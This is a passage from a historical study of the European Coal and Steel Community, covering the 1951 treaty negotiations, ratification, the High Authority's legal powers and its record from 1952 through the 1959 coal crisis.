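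France could not force the break-up on its own, so Monnet went to McCloy, whom he knew well. McCloy had heard more about the French proposal before its announcement than Acheson had. Acheson (1950), in a telegram of 10 May, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, said that Schuman had mentioned it only casually and in general terms, while Monnet had talked it through with McCloy the night before. Bruce advised in May 1950 that the United States should not even send observers to the conference, but American officials waited in the corridors. Maurice Lagrange, a French lawyer at the talks, recalled that once or twice the French had to rush them out to keep them from running into the Germans.

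Bowie went back and forth between Bonn and Paris. He also worked with Monnet and the Germans on two articles of the treaty, one against cartels and one on firms with too much market power, according to the political scientist Thomas Remington's *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity* in Engelsberg Ideas. Germany would not accept such rules unless they applied to everyone, and industrialists in the other countries disliked them almost as much. The New York Times reported in January 1951 that Germans and Belgians were the most stubborn defenders of cartels, with the French and Luxembourg steel associations close behind.

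On 27 January 1951 a German official noted that the two sides had more or less agreed, with steel firms allowed to get about 75 per cent of their coke from their own mines. The industrialists wanted more, so Adenauer went back to McCloy, who wrote to him on 12 February that the offer was the absolute limit. They argued sharply when they met a few days later. An editor's footnote to Böker (1951), *Aufzeichnung des Referenten Böker*, in the published German diplomatic papers, quotes the diary of Otto Lenz, Adenauer's chief aide. By Lenz's account, they argued over the 75 per cent rule and the end of the DKV, Adenauer conceded nothing, and McCloy was hardly taking part by the end of the meeting.

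McCloy reported to Acheson that he had defended the French case, arguing that if the Ruhr steel firms controlled their own coal, they could expand in a shortage while other steelmakers went without. Adenauer answered that he had already angered the industrialists by agreeing to give workers' representatives seats on company boards. He feared that the Social Democrats, the industrialists and the unions together could defeat the treaty in the Bundestag, the lower house. On 20 February he argued instead that the treaty would itself prevent a dangerous concentration of power and a new German war potential, but he offered to look at the disputed points again.

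Adenauer wrote to the High Commission on 14 March 1951 with a plan similar to Bowie's. The delegations initialled the treaty five days later, the High Commission approved the plan on 29 March, and the Six signed in Paris on 18 April. The twelve giant steel companies became 24, without expropriation, and those that kept mines could meet no more than 75 per cent of their coal needs from them. The DKV, the Ruhr's central coal sales agency, was to close by 1952.

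*The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) concludes from this that the Community was really a bargain between West Germany and the United States, and notes that the safeguards later proved unenforceable. The idea of a German-American bargain fits the settlement of early 1951 very well, but the Council of Ministers, the help for Belgian coal and the Italian tariffs came out of talks among the Six. The Americans were also pressing for terms that Monnet had asked for. At Bowie's farewell in December 1951, Bérard joked that he had sometimes asked Bowie what the French government's instructions were, because Bowie knew them better than he did.

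Britain had refused to join, but as an occupying power it still had to agree to end the Allied controls. In May 1951 the Foreign Office (1951) advised the Cabinet to give up the Ruhr Authority and the steel limits once the treaty was in operation. French officials had told the British that Allied inspectors would go on checking how German firms used their finished steel, and that the Allies would still handle the break-up outside the treaty. West Germany therefore became an equal member of the Community while still under some Allied controls. France still held the Saar in a customs union, and the French and West German governments exchanged letters saying that Germany's signature did not recognise the arrangement.

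| Party | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Equal standing; an end to the Ruhr Authority and the steel limits | The joint sales agency; part of the steel firms' hold on coal; a levy on its mines to help Belgium's |
| France | Coke on the same terms as German steelmakers; a lasting say over German industry | Its controls as an occupier; protection for its own steelmakers |
| Belgium | Five years of help for its mines | Control over coal imports |
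| Italy | Five years of tariffs; access to ore | Protection after that |
| Netherlands and Luxembourg | The Council; open markets for their exports | The veto they would have had in an ordinary committee of governments |

### Ratification

The treaty then had to pass six parliaments. The votes below are from CVCE's *Ratification of the ECSC Treaty* (1997), except the Bundestag's, which is from *Time*.

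| Country | Lower house | Upper house |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 62 to 6 (October 1951) | 36 to 2 (February 1952) |
| France | 377 to 233 (December 1951) | 182 to 32 (April 1952) |
| West Germany | 232 to 143, 3 abstaining (January 1952) | Approved (February 1952) |
| Luxembourg | 47 to 4 (May 1952) | None |
| Belgium | 191 to 13, 13 abstaining (June 1952) | 102 to 4, 58 abstaining (February 1952) |
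| Italy | 265 to 98 (June 1952) | Standing vote (March 1952) |

CVCE's *Table comparing the votes cast during ratification of the ECSC Treaty* (2011) gives 378 votes in favour in the Bundestag. That must be the total number of ballots, since the 232 votes in favour, 143 against and 3 abstentions add up to 378.

Communists voted against the treaty everywhere, calling it an American instrument for war against the Soviet bloc and an attack on workers. In Belgium the Socialist senators abstained out of concern for the mines. The German Social Democrats opposed it for different reasons. In March 1951, *The Liaison and Political Reports Division to the Office* (McCloy, 1951) relayed a conversation in which Schumacher called American support for the plan part of a Franco-American conspiracy against German workers. He said nobody could talk of equality while the German economy had to prop up an overbuilt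 French steel industry, and that closing the DKV would cost miners their jobs. The American officials thought he was partly worried about losing the trade unions, whose support for his position was doubtful. According to Time, Adenauer won over the Ruhr industrialists in his own coalition by getting the Allies to promise to end their controls over coal exports and steel capacity sooner.

In France, steelmakers were among the plan's strongest opponents. They had not been consulted, their costs were higher than in the Ruhr, and they stood to lose a protected market. Monnet quarrelled with them openly and accused them of submitting false output figures. François Valéry, who handled the foreign ministry's dealings with the planning commission, said years later that the plan was meant to get rid of uncompetitive firms, which he called old tubs that could not keep up with the convoy. CVCE's *Ratification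 of the ECSC Treaty* records that company heads put a draft opinion against ratification to the Economic Council, an advisory body, which rejected the draft.

The Gaullists objected to the High Authority's supranational powers. The French government had to call two confidence votes in the National Assembly, and deputies demanded continued investment in French coal and steel and a canal along the Moselle, which would make it cheaper to ship coke to Lorraine. In the upper house, some conservatives joined the Gaullists and Communists, and the treaty looked likely to fail until the government made promises about coke supplies. About a third of the members still voted neither for nor against it. The treaty came into force on 23 July 1952.

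### What the bargain rested on

West Germany was the only one of the Six under occupation, so the others had something to offer it. Ending the Ruhr Authority and the limits on German steel was a smaller concession for France than it seemed, because both were failing, but it mattered a great deal to a German government that wanted its sovereignty back. If Germany had refused the treaty, its coal and steel firms would still have been broken up under Law 27, and it would not have gained equality with the other members. This bargaining advantage was short-lived. The Germans raised their demands within three months of the Korean invasion, and by 1955, when the occupation ended, the others would have had very little left to offer.

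The United States could press both main parties, because it had a large say in when West Germany recovered its sovereignty and France depended on American aid. It also had unusually little stake in the details, since the treaty would not bind American steelworks. Neither Britain nor any of the Six had both advantages, and probably no one else could have convinced Adenauer that 75 per cent was the limit.

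The effect of the Soviet threat is harder to judge. Monnet and Schuman made their proposal before the Korean War, and the war at first made the Germans harder to deal with in the talks. But Washington cared whether France and Germany settled their differences because it feared the Soviet Union, and the same fear made Adenauer want a place in the West badly enough to fight his own industrialists for it. Without that fear, the Americans might have gone home, as they did after 1919, and France would have had to bargain over the Ruhr with whatever leverage it could keep.

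## What the coal and steel treaty allowed the High Authority to do

In its 1950 Declaration, the French government promised an authority whose decisions would bind the member countries, without listing those decisions. The 1951 treaty lists them across a hundred articles, available in English in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). The High Authority could act alone on information, taxes, investment, prices and cartels, but it needed the national ministers' approval to ration production or punish a state.

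### The High Authority and the bodies around it

The High Authority had nine members with six-year terms, and no more than two could share a nationality. French and German members together could therefore hold at most four seats, one short of the five votes needed for a decision. The six governments chose the first eight members by unanimous agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. After the first six years, a third of the seats came up for renewal every two years, and the governments and the remaining members took turns filling them. The governments could then make their choices by a five-sixths majority. Each government could still veto candidates, but after it had used two vetoes on a single vacancy, or four when several seats were being filled, another government could ask the Court to strike down any further veto as abusive (Article 10).

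Members of the High Authority could not take instructions from any government or organisation. They could have no business interest in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards. Article 9 uses the word "supranational", which the drafters had cut from the Declaration. Only the Court could remove a member, at the request of the High Authority or the Council, for gross fault or because the member no longer met the conditions for the job.

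The Assembly debated the High Authority's annual report each year and could force all nine members to resign together by passing a motion of censure on it. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast, and those votes had to be a majority of all delegates. The Assembly had 78 delegates, 18 each from France, West Germany and Italy, ten each from Belgium and the Netherlands, and four from Luxembourg. Each parliament sent some of its own members, though a country could hold direct elections instead. The Assembly could not make laws, or amend or block the High Authority's decisions.

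The Court had seven judges, whom the governments appointed by agreement for six years. A state or the Council could ask it to annul a High Authority decision that went beyond its powers, broke an important rule of procedure, violated the treaty or abused a power. Firms could challenge decisions addressed to them, but could attack a general rule only by arguing that it was an abuse of power against them. Appeals had to be filed within one month and usually did not suspend the decision. The judges could not reassess the High Authority's reading of the economic facts unless it had abused its powers or clearly misread the treaty. If a state complained that the High Authority was causing "fundamental and persistent disturbances" in its economy, however, the Court could examine whether the High Authority's answer was well founded (Article 37).

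The treaty also set up a Consultative Committee of 30 to 51 people, divided equally among producers, workers, and a third group of consumers and dealers. The Council appointed them, choosing the producers and workers from lists in which their organisations named two candidates for each seat. The High Authority had to consult the committee before it imposed quotas or fixed prices, but did not have to follow its advice.

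Under Article 14, the High Authority could issue decisions, recommendations and opinions. Decisions were binding in full. Recommendations were binding as to their aim but left the choice of means to the state or firm that received them. Opinions were not binding.

### Article 28 and the vote of a large producer

The Council of Ministers had one minister from each government. The High Authority often had only to consult the Council and could then act even if the ministers disagreed. For some measures it needed the Council's assent, which usually meant a vote under Article 28. A few measures required approval from two thirds of the ministers or from all of them.

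Under Article 28, the ministers could give their assent in two ways. The first required votes from at least four of the six ministers, including one from a state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the vote was three against three, the High Authority could resubmit its proposal, which then passed if two states of that size were in favour. The article names no country, so a state could gain or lose this position as its output changed. In 1952 only France and West Germany were large enough.

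The first condition was less of a privilege than it looks. Four or more of the six ministers could vote in favour in 22 combinations, and the condition excluded only the one in which the four smaller states outvoted France and West Germany. The rule on ties allowed four more, in which France and West Germany had the support of one smaller state.

Neither large state could therefore block a measure alone. The Ruhr had most of the Community's coal, but a West German minister who opposed production quotas needed the support of either France or two of the smaller states. France likewise needed either West Germany or two of the smaller states. The four smaller states could block a measure that both large ones wanted only if all four voted against it.

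The table lists the main powers, the Council's part in each and the most that the High Authority could fine a firm.

| Power | Council's part | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and checking information (Article 47) | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay |
| Levy on production (49, 50) | Consulted on the method; two-thirds vote for a rate above 1% | Surcharge of 5% for each quarter of delay |
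| Loans to coal and steel firms (54) | None; unanimous assent for works outside the two industries | None |
| Review of investment plans (54) | None | The money improperly spent on the project |
| Production quotas in a manifest crisis (58) | Assent under Article 28 | The value of the excess output |
| Allocation in a shortage (59) | Decides by unanimity; if it fails to agree, the High Authority allocates | Twice the value of the goods withheld or diverted |
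| Price rules, maximum and minimum prices (60, 61) | Consulted | Twice the value of the irregular sales, doubled for a second offence |
| Cartels (65) | None | Twice the turnover in the goods concerned, or 10% of annual turnover if the cartel restricted output |
| Mergers (66) | None in single cases; assent to rules exempting small mergers | 15% of the value of the assets |
| Sanctions on states (88) | Two-thirds vote | Not applicable |
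| Cases the treaty did not foresee (95) | Unanimous assent | Set in each case |

### Information and money

The High Authority could demand any information it needed for its work and have it checked on the spot. Its inspectors had the same rights in each country as that country's own tax officials (Article 86). A firm that evaded a request or knowingly gave false figures faced a fine. The treaty protected trade secrets, such as a firm's costs and customers, and a firm could sue if the High Authority leaked them.

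The secrecy rule limited how much French governments worried about the Ruhr could learn. The High Authority could publish useful data, but its French members could not pass a German company's confidential figures to Paris. The treaty also dropped the public reports by a United Nations representative that the Declaration had proposed. Article 93 required only that the High Authority keep the United Nations regularly informed.

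The levy was a tax that the High Authority set and collected directly from firms. The rate was a percentage of each product's average value and could not exceed 1 per cent unless two thirds of the Council agreed. The levy was separate from the temporary payment that German and Dutch mines made to Belgian mines. It covered running costs, research, help for workers who lost their jobs, and losses on the High Authority's loans and guarantees that its reserve could not cover. Governments usually had to match the aid to workers.

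The presidents of the Court, the High Authority, the Assembly and the Council settled the administrative budget estimates together, without a vote by national parliaments or the Council. The High Authority then had to collect the money (Article 78). It could also borrow, but only to lend to others. Its income came from a levy on firms rather than yearly contributions from member states, so an angry member could not easily cut it off as long as firms paid.

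### A steelmaker plans a new mill

Suppose a Ruhr steelmaker with annual sales of 500 million marks wants to build a rolling mill for 100 million. It has 40 million of its own and plans to borrow the rest. This example follows the steps in Article 54 but uses invented figures.

The High Authority can require firms to report projects above a certain size before they start. If the steelmaker does not report its project, it risks a fine of up to five million marks, and about 68,000 more for each day it delays. The High Authority compares the plan with its published programme for the industry, which estimates how much capacity the Community will need. After hearing the steelmaker's arguments, it may issue an opinion with reasons, and it must do so if the steelmaker asks. It sends the opinion to the steelmaker and the West German government, and publishes a list of the opinions it has given.

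A firm that receives a favourable opinion on its investment plan may get a loan or a guarantee from the High Authority, though it has no right to either. If the High Authority objects only because it thinks Europe has enough rolling mills, its opinion is advice. The firm can still borrow from a bank and build, although the bank may hesitate after seeing the opinion in the published list.

The opinion becomes binding only if the High Authority finds that financing or running the mill would require subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty forbids. The firm may then use only its own funds. French officials told the British that this meant money the company had earned itself, and that the ban covered unsecured loans from banks or governments. With 40 million marks of its own, our steelmaker would have to build something smaller or wait. If it borrowed the other 60 million anyway,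 the High Authority could fine it up to that amount. The firm could appeal to the Court, but the judges would mostly have to accept the High Authority's view of the economics. The Council has no vote at any stage.

The *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, which the Six signed with the treaty, let the High Authority ask for investment plans as soon as it existed, but required it to set a later date for the ban on borrowing. Orders that firms had placed before 1 March 1951 were exempt.

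Herbert Morrison, the British foreign secretary, told the Cabinet in the Foreign Office's *Schuman Treaty* (1951) that Article 54 was likely to be the best long-term safeguard against excessive growth of German steel capacity. When British officials asked the French whether the article would have that effect, Hirsch and his colleagues said that it was not meant to hold back capacity in any country, and that they wanted to limit only nationalist expansion that needed protection to survive.

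The text supports the French answer, since the ban depends on whether a project needs illegal help, not on its size or purpose. A profitable company could build as much as it could pay for. The treaty made secret expansion difficult and expansion that depended on subsidies illegal, but it has no equivalent of the Allied steel ceiling. In peacetime the German steel industry could otherwise grow as large as demand allowed.

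### Quotas, shortages and prices

The High Authority was supposed to influence output by indirect means first, for example by working with governments on public orders for steel. If demand fell and these means were not enough, it could declare a manifest crisis. The treaty set no figure for how far demand had to fall. The High Authority then had to consult the Consultative Committee and obtain the Council's assent under Article 28 before giving firms production quotas. It could also charge firms for output above a set level and use the money to keep workers employed at firms that had fallen below it. If the High Authority did nothing, the Council could order it to introduce quotas, but only by a unanimous vote.

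Quotas were easier to end than to start. If the High Authority proposed ending them, they lapsed unless all six ministers voted to keep them. If a government proposed it, a majority of the Council was enough to keep them. Unlike quotas, minimum prices did not need the Council's approval. The High Authority could set them in a manifest crisis, or when one was imminent, after consulting the committee and the Council. It could set maximum prices in the same way at any time.

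When the High Authority found a serious shortage of coal or steel, it told the Council and proposed measures, and only a unanimous Council could stop it. The Council then had to agree unanimously on which uses had priority and how much to export. If it failed to agree, the High Authority itself divided the supply among the six countries, according to their consumption and exports and "independently of the location of production".

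A minister who held out could not use this unanimity rule to block a decision, as such rules normally allow, because the decision then passed to the High Authority. Hirsch told the British that the drafters intended this, because West Germany was not in NATO and they did not want it to use a veto to ignore the needs of Western defence. If the Germans blocked the Council, he expected the High Authority to act responsibly towards the other members' obligations.

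Article 59 also replaced the Ruhr Authority. In a shortage, it let a French steelworks claim part of the Ruhr's coke and gave a German steelworks the same claim on French supplies. Each government shared out its national allocation at home, and the High Authority ensured that individual steelworks and mines got fair amounts.

In normal times the price rules mattered more. Firms had to publish their prices and could not charge a buyer more because of his nationality, which ended the legal basis for the higher prices that Ruhr mines had charged abroad. Each firm chose the place its list prices applied from, and the buyer paid freight from there. A seller could lower its price to match a rival's delivered price, but could undercut the rival only within limits set by the High Authority. Railways had to charge the same for cross-border coal as for domestic coal on the same route (Article 70).

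### Cartels and mergers

Article 65, which Bowie helped draft, banned agreements between firms to fix prices, restrict output or investment, or divide markets. Such agreements were void, and national courts could not enforce them. The High Authority could allow firms to specialise or to buy and sell jointly if this brought a substantial improvement, went no further than necessary and did not let them control prices or escape competition. The High Authority alone judged whether an agreement qualified, subject to appeal.

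Under Article 66, firms needed the High Authority's permission to merge, including by buying another company's shares or gaining control of it through a loan. The High Authority had to refuse if the new group could hold back competition in a large part of the market, or would gain an artificially privileged position in access to supplies or customers. The second test suited the Ruhr problem well, because a steel company that bought coal mines could use them to gain such a position. If firms merged illegally, the High Authority could order them to separate. If they refused, it could suspend their voting rights in the new company, have a court appoint an administrator, or force a sale.

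Article 66 dealt with firms that combined after 1952. Carret (2023), in *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition in the European Coal and Steel Community*, cites Paul Reuter's observation that the treaty did not make monopoly illegal in itself. France could therefore keep its state coal company. The High Authority could act against a dominant firm only if it misused its position, first with recommendations and then, if these failed, by setting its prices or production programme.

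Carret also notes that other articles give the High Authority the powers that Article 65 denies to cartels. The Authority could set quotas and price floors and share out raw materials, much as the International Steel Cartel had tried to do between the wars. Critics who called the plan a new cartel were right in this respect. Unlike a cartel, however, the High Authority had to publish reasons that a court could review, and it needed ministers' consent to set quotas.

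### Enforcement

A High Authority decision that ordered a firm to pay money had the same force as a court judgment. A minister in the firm's country checked that the document was genuine, and the national courts and bailiffs then collected the debt. Only the Community's Court could suspend enforcement (Article 92). Velay (1955), in *An Economic Study of the Schuman Plan*, remarked that the High Authority's real power would therefore ultimately depend on the goodwill of the member countries.

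The High Authority could not fine states. If it thought a government was breaking the treaty, it heard the government's side, recorded the breach in a reasoned decision and set a deadline for complying. The government had two months to appeal to the Court. If the government lost its appeal or missed the deadline, the High Authority could ask the Council to approve sanctions by a two-thirds vote, or four of the six ministers. The treaty does not bar the accused government from voting, so it could block sanctions with the votes of two others. The treaty's wording is unclear on whether the four also had to include a large producer.

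The High Authority had two sanctions against a member state. It could withhold money it owed the state, and it could let the other members suspend the common market's rules against that state, for instance by bringing back tariffs on its steel. Losing five neighbouring markets was a serious threat to a government that wanted to export steel. If both sanctions failed, the High Authority had to "lay the matter before the Council", and the article sets out no further step.

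### What stayed with the states and the firms

Article 83 did not restrict who could own firms. Governments could nationalise their mines or sell them, provided that the firms followed the same rules as everyone else. So the British Labour government could have joined and kept its coal board, although it would have lost control over prices and subsidies. Mines and mills stayed under their own countries' laws and police. Managers decided what to produce and whom to hire, except during a crisis or a shortage.

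Governments also kept control of general economic policy, taxes, most wage policy and the running of the railways. The High Authority could intervene on wages mainly when firms used abnormally low pay to undercut others. Each state set its own tariffs on imports from outside the Community, within limits that the Council could fix only unanimously. This division of powers could create the pressures behind Haas's theory of spillover.

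The treaty has no rules on weapons. Its annex on products, CVCE's *Definition of the terms coal and steel* (1951), defines the two industries by listing the output of mines, coke ovens and steelworks, down to goods such as plate and rails, but not what other firms made from them. The High Authority had no power over a factory that turned plate into tanks. Steelworks had to report how much plate they made and publish its price, and they could not refuse a buyer for being French. But the High Authority could not forbid them to sell to an arms factory. In West Germany that was still a matter for the Allied inspectors.

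The treaty was to run for fifty years (Article 97) and had no clause on withdrawal or expulsion. Any substantive amendment had to pass all six parliaments. A simpler procedure could adapt the High Authority's powers to new conditions, but could not change the balance between the institutions. It needed the votes of five of the six ministers, the Court's approval and a three-quarters vote in the Assembly. A government that wanted to leave before 2002 would have had to persuade the other five or break the treaty. The fifty-year term was meant to hold Germany to its commitments as it recovered.

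## The coal and steel pool in operation, 1952 to 2002

The High Authority began work in Luxembourg in August 1952, with Monnet as its president. According to Kaiser's *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration*, Monnet said the following February that he needed only four months to teach his staff to think "along European instead of national lines". Many of them came from the industries they now supervised. Tony Rollman, who handled steel in the market division, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in the 1930s. Hermann Dehnen, who handled coal, had worked for the German coal cartel from 1933 to 1945. Monnet kept obvious lobbyists off the nine-member executive, but governments and trade associations largely controlled the hiring of the experts under it.

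### Opening the markets

The common market for coal, iron ore and scrap opened on 10 February 1953. Ordinary steel followed in May 1953 and special steels in August 1954. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) calls the opening mainly symbolic, because governments were by then enforcing almost no tariffs or quotas on these goods. Italy's steel tariff was the main exception. The remaining barriers were prices, freight rates and cheap credit, which were harder to see.

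The High Authority settled the complaint that had divided Paris and Bonn since 1949. Ruhr mines could no longer openly charge foreign customers more than German ones, and Kaiser counts the end of this double pricing among the few changes with lasting effects. The High Authority also capped the price of Ruhr coal until 1956. The mine owners disliked the cap, but the German government did not want higher coal prices either.

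The High Authority had less success with steel prices. In 1954 it admitted that most firms did not keep to their published prices, and it responded with the "Monnet margin", which let firms depart from their lists by up to 2.5 per cent. The French government sued, and the European Court of Justice struck the margin down in *France v High Authority* (1954), the first case on its register. Haas took the margin as a sign of flexibility. William Diebold, an American economist who published a long study of the Community in 1959, thought it showed that the High Authority could not enforce its rules. Diebold's reading fits better, since firms went on selling at prices that differed from their lists.

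Steel producers also formed a cartel in 1953 to fix prices in export markets such as Sweden. Monnet promised to check whether the treaty allowed the cartel, and concluded that it did not seem to be prohibited.

Output and trade still grew quickly. The tonnages in the table come from Tanaka's (田中) *ヨーロッパ石炭鉄鋼共同体は失敗だったのか？* ("Was the European Coal and Steel Community a Failure?"), and the percentages from Poelmans's *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*. Both sets of figures count the Saar as German, although it rejoined Germany only in 1957.

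| Crude steel | 1952, million tonnes | 1957, million tonnes | Share of the Six, 1952 | Share, 1957 | Share, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany with the Saar | 18.6 | 28.0 | 44.4% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| France | 10.9 | 14.1 | 26.0% | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Italy | 3.5 | 6.8 | 8.4% | 11.4% | 17.7% |
| Belgium | 5.2 | 6.3 | 12.4% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Luxembourg | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7.2% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
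| Netherlands | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Total steel output rose by 43 per cent between 1952 and 1957, from 41.9 to 59.8 million tonnes, and reached 107 million in 1969. Trade in steel among the Six rose much faster over the same five years, from 2.1 to 5.7 million tonnes. Trade in iron ore rose from 9.4 to 14.3 million tonnes and trade in coal from 16.3 to 19.8 million.

The German historian Werner Bührer, whose work Tanaka summarises, concludes from these figures that the Community did well economically. The output figures are weak evidence for that, because the Six's steel industry grew at about the same pace as the rest of the world's. Their share of world output, excluding China, was 19.6 per cent in 1952 and 19.1 per cent in 1967. Trade is better evidence. Steel crossing borders rose from roughly a twentieth of output to a tenth, and Haas cited this kind of growth as proof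 that a common market existed. But a boom and falling transport costs would also have increased trade, and Diebold found little sign that the Community itself had changed who produced what or who sold to whom.

The American historian John Gillingham came to the same view in a 1991 book on the Community's origins and first years. "The economic impact of the community was slight," he wrote, in a passage that Alter and Steinberg quote. He found that it had neither reformed how firms did business nor moved economic policy from national governments to Luxembourg, even for heavy industry. France's main economic reason for wanting the pool also lost much of its force in the 1950s, when American coking coal became plentiful and cheap and made Lorraine less dependent on the Ruhr.

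### Scrap and the Meroni judgment

The High Authority's most ambitious scheme in these years concerned scrap iron, which steelmakers melt down in place of pig iron. The Community was short of scrap, and imported scrap cost more. If buyers had competed freely, the price of all scrap would have risen to the import price. The High Authority therefore made every steel firm pay into a common fund, which refunded the extra cost of imports.

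Suppose steelmakers bought 20 million tonnes of scrap at home at $40 a tonne and another 4 million from abroad at $60 (invented figures). Refunding the $20 difference on imports would cost $80 million, or about $3.33 a tonne when spread over all 24 million tonnes, so every steelmaker would pay about $43 a tonne instead of $60. Scrap dealers would bear most of the loss. The lower price would also encourage steelmakers to use more scrap and so need more imports.

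Agencies in Brussels ran the fund under private law and set each firm's rate, as Patrin explains in *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (2021). When two Italian steel companies did not pay the amounts the agencies had calculated, the High Authority used those calculations to issue binding orders against them. The companies challenged the orders before the European Court of Justice, which annulled them in June 1958 in a pair of rulings, one of them *Meroni v High Authority* (1958).

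The Court reasoned that the High Authority had to explain its decisions, publish certain information and answer to judges, while the Brussels agencies did none of this. Handing its choices over to them would let the High Authority escape controls that the treaty had placed on it. It could therefore delegate clearly defined tasks of execution, under its own supervision, but not the discretion to make economic policy. The judges also let the companies challenge the scheme's general rules when contesting a bill based on them, although the time limit for challenging the rules directly had passed. This gave firms a much better chance against the High Authority than the treaty's wording suggested.

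The High Authority ended the scheme later that year, and arguments over who owed what continued into the 1960s. EU lawyers still cite the judgment when they discuss how much power the Union may give to its agencies.

### The Ruhr sales cartel and the return of the big steel firms

The settlement of 1951 required the DKV, the joint agency that sold the Ruhr's coal, to close. It did, and in 1953 the mine owners replaced it with six sales agencies under a common organisation, an arrangement that in practice worked much like the DKV. After three years of negotiation, the High Authority approved three agencies in 1956, with a joint office that dealt with the largest customers.

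The owners then asked for a single agency again, arguing that the coal glut had made joint selling more necessary. The High Authority refused in 1960, and the Court upheld the refusal in 1962. In 1963 the High Authority approved two agencies. The Dutch government thought this was still too much concentration and sued, but lost in 1964. In 1968 and 1969, with strong encouragement from the West German government, the owners put most of the Ruhr's mines into one company, Ruhrkohle AG, which made joint selling largely irrelevant. By then buyers could choose oil or American coal instead, and a Ruhr monopoly was much less dangerous to French steelmakers than it would have been in 1951.

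The steel firms did not have to wait as long. By 1958 the High Authority had dealt with 104 merger cases, 46 of them German, and according to Kaiser it had prohibited none. It argued, much as the old cartels had, that larger firms would be more modern and efficient. August Thyssen-Hütte applied in 1958 to take over Phoenix-Rheinrohr, another piece of the steel trust that the Allies had broken up, but disliked the High Authority's conditions and withdrew. It got approval in 1963.

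Poelmans tested whether the Community had kept West German industry "small", which she takes to have been its main aim. She calculated the largest firms' share of output from the Community's own statistics and counted the mergers recorded in the High Authority's archives. She also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. She had enough data to calculate the index for coal only in Belgium and West Germany, and for steel only across the Community as a whole. The index rose in all three cases.

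By one count, there were 63 concentrations in West German coal and steel between 1952 and 1967. Of these, 42 joined steelmakers to other steel or steel-processing firms and 13 joined coal companies to each other. Only eight reunited coal with steel, the combination that had worried the French most, and these came mainly in the first years. West Germany had 71 coal companies in 1952 and 34 in 1967. Its three largest steel producers made 30 per cent of its steel in 1952, 24.5 per cent in 1961 and 51.4 per cent in 1969. The 1969 figure is for groups of linked companies and the earlier ones are for single firms, so part of the jump may come from the change in definition.

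Poelmans concludes that the attempt to keep West Germany small failed. Thyssen alone produced 11.4 per cent of the Community's steel in 1969, or about 12 million tonnes, more than all of France had made in 1952. But the old steel trust, Vereinigte Stahlwerke, had produced 23.5 per cent before the war, and Poelmans says that Thyssen's position was not comparable. Her figures also show that West Germany's share of the Community's steel fell between 1952 and 1967, mostly because Italy built large new works on the coast. The High Authority had very little to do with either trend. It could not limit a country's output in normal times, and it did not want to use its power over mergers.

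### The coal crisis of 1958 and 1959

The treaty's drafters had mainly been thinking about shortages. Until 1957 most people in the industry expected coal to stay scarce, and then demand fell. Oil was replacing coal in homes and factories, steelworks needed less coke per tonne of output, and lower Atlantic freight rates made American coal cheaper than much of Europe's. Coal stocks at the Community's pitheads rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958.

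Belgium suffered most, because its southern mines were old and expensive to run and its neighbours could sell coal in Belgium freely. By the spring of 1959, about seven million tonnes of coal lay unsold there. The Ruhr had a surplus of more than 14 million tonnes, and its mines had laid off 20,000 miners, according to TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits*. That January, a Council of Europe committee had proposed a resolution urging the High Authority to use its powers "to the full" (Czernetz, 1959, *Reply to the Sixth General Report of the High Authority*).

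The High Authority wanted the Council of Ministers to agree that there was a manifest crisis, which would allow the Authority to set quotas for each firm and restrict imports. It put forward a programme in April 1959 and discussed it with the ministers at private meetings. By 2 May it had softened its position and noted that the mines' own production plans for the year already matched its forecasts. Two days later Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister presiding over the Council, offered a redraft. His *Suggestions faites le 4 mai 1959* (Jeanneney, 1959) took up the point about the mines' plans and concluded that quotas were unnecessary. The German government proposed helping Belgium instead, with subsidies and a cut of about three million tonnes in Belgian output.

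On 11 May the High Authority sent the Council its formal plan, which kept both the production controls and the import restrictions. The ministers met in Strasbourg on 14 May. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the plan, and France, West Germany and Italy voted against it (Laybourn, 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Le Monde).

Luxembourg's minister had at first agreed only conditionally, and Jeanneney pressed him several times for a firm answer. Neither Luxembourg's vote nor Italy's could have changed the result, because under Article 28 the plan needed the vote of France or West Germany.

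Each government had its own reasons for opposing the plan. Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, opposed quotas and preferred to tax competing fuels and put a tariff on coal from outside the Community, including $4.76 a ton on American coal. The French thought that cutting French output to help Belgium would export unemployment to France. Italy mined hardly any coal and wanted to keep buying it cheaply from America. Jeanneney told reporters that a supranational authority should not restrict the production of individual firms, and that the Council had only refused permission for a plan it found too *dirigiste*. He added that each state could still limit imports on its own.

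The countries' differing ability to protect their own mines explains much of the vote. France and West Germany still controlled their trade with the rest of the world, so they could protect their miners without the High Authority's help. Belgium could not protect its mines from Ruhr coal without breaking the treaty, and its minister threatened to break it if the meeting produced nothing.

At the evening session the ministers therefore raised the aid for Belgian miners on short time from two to five million dollars, enough to add a fifth of their former wages to their unemployment benefit until September. They accepted in principle that the Belgian government could subsidise coal prices and that the High Authority would pay part of the labour costs of closing pits. They did not approve the High Authority's request to go on paying for coal storage. In December the High Authority used its power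 to deal with serious disturbances in a member's economy and partly closed the Belgian market to coal from the other five members, so Belgium legally got much of what its minister had threatened to take.

Alter and Steinberg describe the vote as in some ways the Community's death knell. The ministers broke no rule, since quotas required their consent. The High Authority could still have set minimum prices without that consent, but unless it also limited imports, this would mostly have helped sellers of American coal. The vote showed that a Community-wide crisis was not enough to bring the treaty's strongest powers into use if the two largest states had other ways of coping.

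### The merger of the executives

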